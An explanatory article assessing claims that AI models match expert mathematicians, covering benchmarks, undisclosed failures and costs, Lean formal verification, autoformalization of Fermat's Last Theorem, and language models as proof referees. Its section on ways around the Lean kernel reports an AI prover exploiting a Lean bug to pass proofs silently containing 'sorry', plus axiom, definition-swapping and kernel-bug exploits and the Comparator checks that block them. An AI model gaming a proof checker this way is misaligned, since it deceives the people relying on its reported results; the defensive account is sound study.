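# Are AI models reaching the level of expert mathematicians, and how credible are the claims?

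## What is being claimed, and what expert mathematicians do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now prove statements that nobody had managed to prove and disprove statements that many specialists believed. In July 2025 they were still startling mathematicians with results in a school contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad, where several models solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*). On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced that, working with Anthropic's model Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Fukui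 (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that within a day dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines, and the organisations behind Lean and its main library had certified it.

Whether results like these put AI systems on a level with expert mathematicians depends on what the mathematicians' daily work involves, and on details that the announcements mostly leave out.

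### Proofs, conjectures, counterexamples and open problems

A proof is a chain of logical steps that shows a statement is true without exception. For example, a little algebra proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even for all of the infinitely many possible pairs. Any odd number has the form 2a + 1, where a is a whole number, so the sum of two of them is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even.

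A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed but nobody has proved or disproved. The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Confirming more cases would make the conjecture more believable but would not prove it. It was still unsolved in August 2026, when *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) included it in a test of 68 unsolved conjectures from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

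A counterexample is a single case that shows a general statement to be false. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim that it always gives a prime is false. Sometimes a counterexample disproves a conjecture only as worded, not as intended. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's models on 200 conjectures from recent papers. One of the counterexamples was a network with a single point, a case that the mathematicians who posed the conjecture very likely never meant to include.

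An open problem is any mathematical question without a known answer, even if nobody has guessed one. One example is how many colours are needed to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. When Adamczewski and Bloom compiled their list, mathematicians had narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7.

### What research consists of

Most of what follows concerns proofs and counterexamples, because those are what AI systems have been producing, but research mathematicians do much more. The fullest recent account of their work is in *First Proof* (2026), the opening paper of a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research. In it, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues divide research into choosing the questions, building the definitions and theories that make the questions approachable, and finding answers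 with rigorous proofs. They think much of the important work is figuring out what the question is, and that the popular picture of mathematicians working on a famous old problem until they solve it is a poor guide to the subject.

The Poincaré conjecture says roughly that a finite three-dimensional space without edges must be a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman proved it, but he could do so only because William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how such objects change. Neither contribution was a proof of the conjecture, so a test that gave credit only for the proof would score both at zero.

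*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the project's second paper, depicts mathematicians' work as a cycle and makes the same point more strongly. It says that discovering interesting conjectures, and the right concepts for approaching them, matters at least as much as proving them. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that within a single proof, formulating the crucial lemmas (smaller statements proved on the way to a larger one) is often much harder than proving them.

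After proving a result, mathematicians have to explain it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts communicating results that others can assess and build on as part of research. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the steps in more detail in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. Someone has to verify the proof and write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it, and eventually they work it into textbooks, usually in a different and better form.

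A person who solves a hard problem usually had to invent a technique, can give a talk about it, and will teach it to students, so a solved problem is decent evidence of these other activities. Tao doubts that this inference holds for AI systems, whose makers have strong reasons to aim only for solved problems.

### Four meanings of "expert level"

On the most modest reading, an expert-level system is one that solves problems which experts can also solve. The olympiad result doesn't meet even this standard, since its problems are puzzles for gifted teenagers. First Proof tests it directly, with questions from working mathematicians who already have a proof and have kept it off the internet. The proofs are at most five pages long in the first batch and eight in the second. Four AI systems attempted the ten problems of the second batch, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven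 of them. Few human experts, if any, could have attempted the whole batch, which ranged from computability theory to von Neumann algebras and for which the organisers recruited thirty referees, three for each problem. On the third batch, in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right and a system called ProofCouncil got nine, according to the scores that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces.

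A different claim is that AI systems solve problems on which experts have failed. The evidence for this is announced results, above all the Riemann hypothesis, and one correct proof establishes the claim for that problem. A proof is stronger evidence of the system's ability if people had tried hard to solve the problem. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, says that many of those solved by AI were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten, and that they were solved by straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He says the opposite of a few others, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of numerous papers.

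Someone who wants to use these systems will care more about whether they succeed reliably and at a known cost. Only a test that fixes its problems beforehand and reports every attempt can answer that, and the answer swings widely with the choice of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom picked conjectures for interest and difficulty and gave each of five models up to $300 per conjecture; GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 and the other four models settled none. Jenne and colleagues drew their 200 conjectures at random from papers posted since February 2026. The models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of them, at a median cost of between $0.41 and $1.71 for each round of attempts. No mathematician checked those 125, and a second run of the same models rejected about a sixth of them, so the two figures differ in rigour as well as in difficulty. Neither has a human figure to stand beside it,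 because mathematicians do not publish their failures either. (On the 68 Erdős conjectures the human score up to August 2026 was, by construction, zero.)

In the most demanding sense, reaching the level of expert mathematicians means handling the whole research cycle, including choosing the questions. No test for this exists. The First Proof organisers wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether an AI system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Only indirect evidence is available, in the form of expert opinion on how original the AI-generated proofs are and on what other mathematicians manage to do with them.

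These four senses are not successive levels of ability. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that a benchmark score and a solved research problem are different kinds of achievement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, settled two conjectures that human experts had been unable to settle, but failed on the other 66 in the same test.

### Five faults in the evidence

To show why arguments about AI and mathematics don't get settled, Tao writes the disputed claim as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether "AI can do research mathematics" because they have filled in the blanks differently. Tao complains that most of the public evidence comes from uncontrolled conditions and doesn't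 specify these details. Adamczewski and Bloom divide this complaint into four faults and add a fifth.

The most basic fault is that companies and researchers announce their successes but not their failures. Without the failures, nobody can calculate the success rate, which is the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Suppose a company publishes ten solutions. If it tried 20 problems, its system succeeded half the time, and a mathematician with a similar problem should try it. If it tried 2,000, the rate is 0.5%, and the same mathematician will almost certainly be disappointed. The announcement could be identical in both cases, and the ten proofs equally correct.

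Something close to this happened in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade, but it did not say how many problems had been attempted. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but he did not say how many (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Outsiders are left with rumour. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500 attempts, which would make the success rate 2%, but this is hearsay and deserves no weight as an estimate.

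Undisclosed cost is a related fault, because failures cost money too. OpenAI estimated that the computing for its ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each, but that covers only the problems it solved. If every attempt had cost $200, the company with 20 attempts would have paid $400 per solution and the company with 2,000 would have paid $40,000. In the Erdős test, GPT-6 Astra's two successes cost $218 and $247, and every failed attempt used its whole budget. Counting those failures, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, about forty times the average cost of the two successes.

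Human guidance, meaning mathematical help that people give while a system works rather than checking or writing up afterwards, can be decisive. Quanta Magazine describes how Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT in 2025 to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method. The model kept producing wrong proofs, so Ryu picked out the correct steps and fed them back. After about twelve hours over three days, he had a simplified case, and the full result took a few more days. By contrast, OpenAI said that most of the hundreds of results it posted in October 2026 came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Even then, the wording of the prompt matters, because an expert can put a good hint into one sentence. People can also influence the outcome after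 the system has finished, by choosing among its attempts. OpenAI did this for some of the answers in its *First Proof submissions*, from February 2026, using human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts.

Contamination is the presence of a solution, or of work close to it, in the material that a model trained on or can look up. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing an existing proof to recombining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research, and they admit that placing a given solution on it can be hard. One problem in First Proof's second batch falls in the middle. It closely resembled another problem that its author had already solved and published. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the earlier proof to the new setting, and several of the solutions borrowed the earlier paper's phrasing line by line, including its labels, without citing it.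 Nobody had published these proofs before, but that doesn't establish how much mathematical ability they demonstrate.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems. Each announcement covers one company's model on problems that company chose, so a list of announcements by date is a bad record of progress. A conjecture settled in August might have been settled by a model from May if anyone had tried it. Comparison is harder still when a result comes from a harness, a program such as ProofCouncil that runs one or more models on a problem with tools, repeated attempts and self-checking. The First Proof organisers found that a harness can improve the mathematics a model produces, at a substantial extra cost, so such a result reflects the model, the harness and the budget together.

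A controlled test can remove most of these faults by fixing the problems, the budget and the harness in advance and allowing no human intervention. The exception is contamination, which depends on which problems the testers choose, and the two main projects made opposite choices. Adamczewski and Bloom use open problems, which have no complete solution to copy, and accept that some may be far too hard for anyone. First Proof uses solved but unpublished problems, so every problem is certain to have an answer of moderate length, and its organisers accept that the supply is small. They estimate that a typical mathematician might create and answer only a few suitable questions a year.

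## How a claimed proof is checked

Language models produce both correct and flawed proofs, and a flawed proof can read just as smoothly as a correct one. The credibility of an announced result therefore depends on how it was checked. If the answer is an object, such as a number or a network, a computer can often test it directly. Otherwise, experts can read the argument, or someone can write it in Lean for a computer to check.

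### Answers that a computer can test

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five smaller fifth powers. In 1966 L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin disproved this with one line:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Lander and Parkin needed a computer search to find the four numbers, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them without trusting the search. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge announced in July 2026 can also be checked without trusting how it was found. Problems like this suit AI systems because a system can make thousands of bad guesses and a short program will reject them.

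Two collections of open problems, HorizonMath with 101 and FrontierMath: Open Problems with 50, contain only questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom explain why they didn't build their own test this way. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object, such as a formula, to check. Even when there is one, the check may be weaker than it looks. Some HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number, and the test accepts a formula that agrees with the number to many decimal places. That is good evidence but not a proof, and HorizonMath itself treats accepted formulas as conjectures. The checking programs can also be faulty. FrontierMath: Open Problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution. Testing candidates also can't show that the required object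 doesn't exist, and FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required form.

### Reading by experts

Mathematicians have always relied on other mathematicians to check proofs of general statements. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this works well but is slow. The theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote in a margin around 1637, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is larger than 2. Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, several mathematicians began checking it, and two months later one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, at first alone and then with Richard Taylor, and published the 129-page proof in 1995.

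Besides correctness, an expert reader can judge a proof's novelty, exposition and citations, as First Proof's referees did. But expert readers are in short supply. A prize offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 wrong proofs in its first year, when each had to be written by hand. In the summer of 2026, a group at the Technion in Haifa posted ten problems in number theory and invited solutions made with AI. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan et al., 2026) reports 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. Some of the correct solutions came from people with no mathematical training, so the organisers would have missed them by reading only professionals' submissions.

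### A small theorem in Lean

Lean moves most of this work to a computer. The previous section proved that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and in Lean the same theorem looks like this:

```
theorem sum_of_odds (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b + 1, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, the theorem written in Lean. It means that if m and n are whole numbers (ℤ) and both are odd, then m + n is even. `Odd` and `Even` come from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proved theorems that most Lean proofs build on. There, `Even k` means that k = r + r for some whole number r, and `Odd k` means that k = 2r + 1 for some whole number r.

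The other three lines are the same proof as before. The two `obtain` lines use the definition of `Odd` to write m as 2a + 1 and n as 2b + 1. To show that m + n is even, the last line sets r to a + b + 1. `omega`, a program for simple arithmetic with whole numbers, then checks the remaining equation, m + n = (a + b + 1) + (a + b + 1). If r were a + b instead, the equation would be false, `omega` would fail and Lean would report an error.

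Programs like `omega`, which Lean users call tactics, are complicated and may contain bugs, but nobody has to trust them. Each tactic must produce a proof term, a full record of the deduction in Lean's basic logic, and a small core program called the kernel checks that record. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, explains that a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof term the tactic produces.

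Every proof also rests on axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent things as the same, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty. These are ordinary assumptions in mathematics, and the command `#print axioms sum_of_odds` lists the axioms the theorem uses. A user can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally but records an extra axiom, `sorryAx`, so the omission appears in the list.

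Jiang and colleagues write that when the kernel accepts a proof, this establishes that the formal statement follows from the declared logic, axioms and libraries. Someone who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement, the definitions behind it and the list of axioms, not the proof. For `sum_of_odds`, that means one line of Lean and two definitions, and it would mean the same if the proof were a million lines long. Euler's conjecture happened to be much harder to disprove than the disproof was to check, and Lean creates the same gap between finding and checking for general theorems. An AI system can try one argument after another, and the kernel rejects the invalid ones with almost no human attention.

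### Ways around the kernel

A file that compiles without errors is still not enough if its author, human or machine, was trying to get it accepted by any means. In December 2025 Jason Rute, a former mathematician, opened a discussion on the Lean community's forum, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025). He argued that Lean had no clear notion of a correct proof for adversarial situations and no guidance on how to verify an important theorem with it, just as amateurs, mathematicians and AI systems were starting to offer Lean files as evidence. One contributor, Niels Voss, listed earlier exploits. In April 2025, for example, a reader noticed that some of the proofs published with the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false. The system had exploited a bug in an old version of Lean that let a search tool that found nothing fill the gap in a proof with `sorry` without giving a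 warning.

Rute asked for trusted files that state the famous open problems and for serious testing of Comparator, a new program he described as in beta at best. Within a year, Comparator had become the standard check. Adamczewski and Bloom accept only Comparator's check in their Erdős test, and passing it is the only requirement on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

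To use Comparator, someone trustworthy writes a challenge file containing the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver submits a separate file. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where hostile code can do little damage, and exports the proof term. Outside the sandbox, it then checks that the statement matches the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the entire proof when rechecking it from the beginning.

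This stops tricks such as changing a definition. Suppose a file redefines `Even` so that every whole number counts as even. The theorem `sum_of_odds` would look the same as before, but its proof would be trivial. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who think they have proved something, warns that a user can redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Comparator compares the theorem and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, so it would reject the altered `Even`.

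Adding an axiom is even easier. Lean lets users declare any axiom, including a false one, and every statement follows from a contradiction. The security company Trail of Bits gave a less obvious example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean has a shortcut, `native_decide`, that runs a calculation as compiled code and adds the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits found that a function for extracting a piece of a text behaved in two ways. For a piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. Together these results "prove" that an empty text isn't empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows in a few lines. Lean's editor showed the blue check marks that normally mean a proof is complete. But the list of axioms had a fourth entry, and Comparator rejects any proof that uses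 an axiom the challenge doesn't permit.

A file can also bypass the kernel's check. One Lean setting turns it off, and code that runs while Lean compiles a file can insert theorems without the kernel checking them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that Comparator defeats this class of attacks because it runs the kernel itself and doesn't rely on anything from the submitter's compilation.

That leaves bugs in the kernel itself. Comparator stops those that work only if hostile code runs alongside the kernel, but with a single kernel it can't stop them all. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`. The conjecture, which is widely believed but unproved, is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean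 accepted the "disproof" because the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug could get any theorem accepted, even under Comparator. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the problem on 28 July.

The usual protection against a kernel bug is to run a second kernel written by someone else. But according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, through a different bug that nanoda's current version had already fixed. Another independent checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developer had ported that part from the official kernel. A few days before Kumar's file, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the Lean Language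 Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that it didn't affect Comparator. AI systems seem to be getting better at both proving theorems and breaking proof checkers.

Still, this is a smaller worry than it sounds. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the Collatz bug; someone had to send a malformed definition directly to the kernel. Anyone can also recheck a formal proof after a bug is fixed. Comparator now has the option to check a proof with several independently written kernels, and a false proof would have to pass all of them. Users must still trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that Comparator and its sandbox work, that no single flaw defeats every kernel, and that the challenge file contains the right statement. The last assumption causes the most trouble in practice.

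### Proving the wrong statement

Here is a natural attempt to state the Erdős–Straus conjecture, from the previous section, in Lean:

```
theorem erdos_straus (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) :
    ∃ x y z : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ x < y ∧ y < z ∧ 4 / n = 1 / x + 1 / y + 1 / z
```

The statement appears to say that for every n above 2, there are different positive whole numbers x, y and z with 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. But ℕ stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Lean rounds down to a natural number when it divides one by another, so 4/5 and 1/2 are both 0.

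With this kind of division the conjecture is easy to prove. If n is 3 or 4, then 4/n rounds down to 1, and x = 1, y = 2, z = 3 gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If n is 5 or more, then 4/n is 0, and x = 2, y = 3, z = 4 gives 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The kernel would accept this proof, the list of axioms would be clean, and Comparator would pass it if this statement were in the challenge file, but the proof has nothing to do with the real conjecture. Writing `(4 : ℚ) / n` repairs the statement by making Lean calculate with fractions.

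Tao warned about this in February 2026. He wrote that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence, but if an AI system generates it without supervision from a Lean expert, the "certificate" may be unsatisfactory or even worthless. He warned that the proof might use additional axioms or malicious code, which Comparator can now catch, or that the formal statement might contain a subtle error that lets the system prove it on a technicality. He saw a particular risk of such errors when an AI system has also written the statement. Boris Alexeev had made much the same point in the discussion that Rute started, saying that wrong statements are the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

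The available figures on how often this happens are partial, but they show that errors come in at several points. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of the problem sets researchers use to test AI provers, finds that the original problem may be ambiguous or false. The translator may also leave out a condition, choose the wrong kind of number, or write conditions that nothing can satisfy, so that the theorem is true but applies to nothing. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) took 227 statements from four university textbooks to test how faithfully AI systems translate them. Before any translation, 18 of these (about 8%) were false as written or had lost necessary context.

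Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted all 353 formal statements then available for Erdős's problems and resolved nine. All nine Lean proofs were valid, but the statements belonged to seven problems, and by their count only four of those were unambiguously resolved. For two others, the agent had settled only some of the parts or a variant. The last asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, which has more than one technical meaning. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under a second, and it is still open under a third.

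Checking a statement takes someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, so a claimed proof of either can be compared against those. Timothy Chow, another participant in the forum discussion, thought that an arbitrary lemma from a new paper would be much harder to check, because the average referee can't tell whether the Lean version matches the written one. For their Erdős test, Adamczewski and Bloom had a program translate 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom reviewed each translation himself. AI systems can also help with the reviewing. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reproduces its makers' instructions to an AI auditor, which were to try special cases and to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, since a deep theorem that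 turns out to be easy has probably been mistranslated. That test would expose the Erdős–Straus statement above within minutes.

### Autoformalization and Fermat's Last Theorem

Until recently, the main objection to formalizing proofs in Lean was the labour. A written proof leaves out obvious steps and cites centuries of published work, whereas Lean requires every step, and Mathlib covers only a small part of known mathematics. Autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, is quickly reducing this labour. The largest example so far is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026.

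Mathematicians had expected formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. A project led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, funded from 2024 to 2029, aims in that time only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. Anthropic's agents, dozens of copies of Claude working in parallel, finished a complete proof in eleven days in August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents generated about six billion tokens (words or word fragments) of output.

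The people at Anthropic wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Their only other input was encouragement and comments on priorities, for example that one theorem should be finished soon. But the mathematics already existed. Claude followed a published, simplified account of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human project. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others were doing. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University research group that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which.

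The agents also made many mathematical mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. Such mistakes waste time, but they can't make the final theorem wrong, because a false lemma has no proof for the kernel to accept. A badly chosen definition in the 13 million lines also can't weaken the result, as long as the final theorem is the right one and its statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

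Anthropic therefore concentrated on checking the complete proof and its final statement. Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it relied on were true, so the team rebuilt everything as a single project and confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms. Comparator then matched the final statement against a reference file that uses only Mathlib, and nanoda accepted every declaration. A full build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. Few theorems suit this kind of check so well, though. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so there is hardly anything in it to get wrong. A theorem about objects that Mathlib doesn't contain needs new definitions, and a person has to read all of them.

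The proof is much less impressive as mathematics for people to use. When asked to compare it with Buzzard's project, Claude listed many defects, including that the proof has no comments, that about two in five of the theorem statements in its files are word-for-word repeats, and that an update of Lean and Mathlib broke or changed 26% of the proof files. Several famous theorems appear under their usual names but only in the special cases that the argument needs. Buzzard still called the proof extraordinary, and he expects such techniques to find errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. Smaller projects are already fairly cheap. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days.

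Autoformalization still fails on some correct arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model in their test might find a proof but be unable to write it in Lean, because the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks. Formalizing those results could take more work than finding the proof.

### Language models as referees

Because so much mathematics isn't yet in Lean, many projects use language models to check written proofs instead. This takes little effort and works in any field. But Lean's kernel checks a proof against fixed rules, while a language model judges whether the argument looks correct, and it can miss the same plausible mistake as the model that wrote the proof.

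The Ramanujan Challenge produced some of the best figures on how good these opinions are. Sorani and colleagues had three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade the written proofs as correct, partial or seriously flawed, and compared the grades with those of human experts. The models agreed with the experts 66.2% of the time. Always giving the experts' most common grade would have matched them 39.4% of the time. In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model graded a proof correct when the experts had not. The experts graded at most 39.4% of the proofs correct and found fault with at least 60.6%, so the models passed at most about 12% of the faulty proofs.

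The researchers then gave the models a more elaborate procedure, with separate summaries of the proof and the supporting code and a comparison between them. Wrong passes fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of verdicts, but the models also rejected more correct proofs, and overall agreement fell to 63.3%. The procedure helped more with the code, which included Lean files, reducing wrong passes from 23.6% to 11.7%. The best models would probably do better, since the three graders were not the strongest available. However, the human experts had read AI-written summaries before they decided, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of AI judgment.

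Error rates of this size are tolerable for sorting submissions but much worse for an automated search. If a system writes 1,000 wrong proofs of an open problem and the referee passes 5% of them, someone has to read 50 convincing but wrong proofs. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, saw this on a small scale. They built a system to attack an open problem about error-correcting codes, which let two people communicate over an unreliable line, and required three models to approve any proof. Of the twelve attempts that got this far, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved three that GPT-5.4 rejected, and described one of the three as rigorous, complete and elegant. With Gemini as the only referee, the system would have announced three solutions to a problem that is still open.

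The third referee, Claude Opus 4.7, returned an error or an unreadable answer in ten of the twelve cases, and the software recorded each of these as a rejection. The system therefore couldn't have approved a correct proof in those ten cases, and nothing in its output revealed this. A referee that rejects every proof will seem very reliable if it is tested only on incorrect ones. Twelve attempts at one problem, with models that newer ones have since surpassed, can't establish an error rate, and no expert examined the three disputed proofs.

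### Questions that a correct proof leaves open

Journals judge a paper on whether its mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who advises the organisation behind Lean, points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean checks only correctness. For example, it can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, a result nobody would publish.

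The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof is new, so one that copies an old argument line by line passes as easily as an original one. It doesn't check citations either, so it can't detect missing credit. Anthropic disclosed the 106 files that Claude had adapted from other people's projects, but every check on the Fermat proof would have given the same result without that disclosure.

A Lean file also doesn't record who had the ideas. The file could be identical whether a mathematician supplied the key lemma or a model found the whole proof from a one-sentence prompt. Jiang and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a research result to publish the proof with a record of the model, tools and computing they used, and of every point at which a person stepped in.

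## Two counterexamples: the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Two months later Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 statement about polynomials. Both disproofs are correct. The Jacobian counterexample fits in three lines and a patient student can check it by hand, whereas the unit distance disproof relies on some of the harder theorems in number theory.

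### Erdős's question about unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, 25 points in a 5 × 5 grid, with neighbours one unit apart, have 40 such pairs, four in each of the five rows and four in each of the five columns.

The same grid has more unit distances if it is shrunk until points a knight's move apart (two steps one way and one step the other) are one unit apart. The grid contains 24 blocks of two points by three, counting both orientations, and the opposite corners of each block form two knight's-move pairs, for a total of 48 unit distances.

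In a large grid, a point away from the edge has four partners in the first arrangement and eight in the second. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives a further example in which one unit is √65 grid steps and such a point has 16 partners, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Longer distances can give still more partners, but more of them fall outside the grid. Erdős balanced these two effects to get at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The number of partners per point therefore grows without limit as n increases, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, because the exponent falls towards 1.

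Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any ε > 0, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) unit distances. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3).

Most specialists believed Erdős's conjecture. Nobody had improved on his grid in 80 years, and mathematicians had proved that it holds for "most" other ways of measuring distance in the plane, as OpenAI (2026) noted in its announcement. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The combinatorialist Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

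### The construction

The model proved that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. Its proof didn't give a value for δ, but within days Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that 0.014 works. With this δ, the guaranteed number of unit distances per point doubles whenever the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. This growth is very slow, but it eventually overtakes Erdős's grid.

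The idea starts from the grid, whose points are the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among these numbers, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one of these factors of 5 by one of these factors of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which give the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices but also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be much larger, which is why Erdős's gain is so small.

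The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. Gaussian integers have degree 2, meaning that each is described by two whole numbers. In other systems, called number fields, each integer takes 2f whole numbers to describe, so the integers form a grid in 2f dimensions. In a suitable field, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, and the number of ways to choose one factor from each pair grows exponentially with f. Projecting a bounded piece of this grid onto the plane places many pairs of its points exactly 1 apart.

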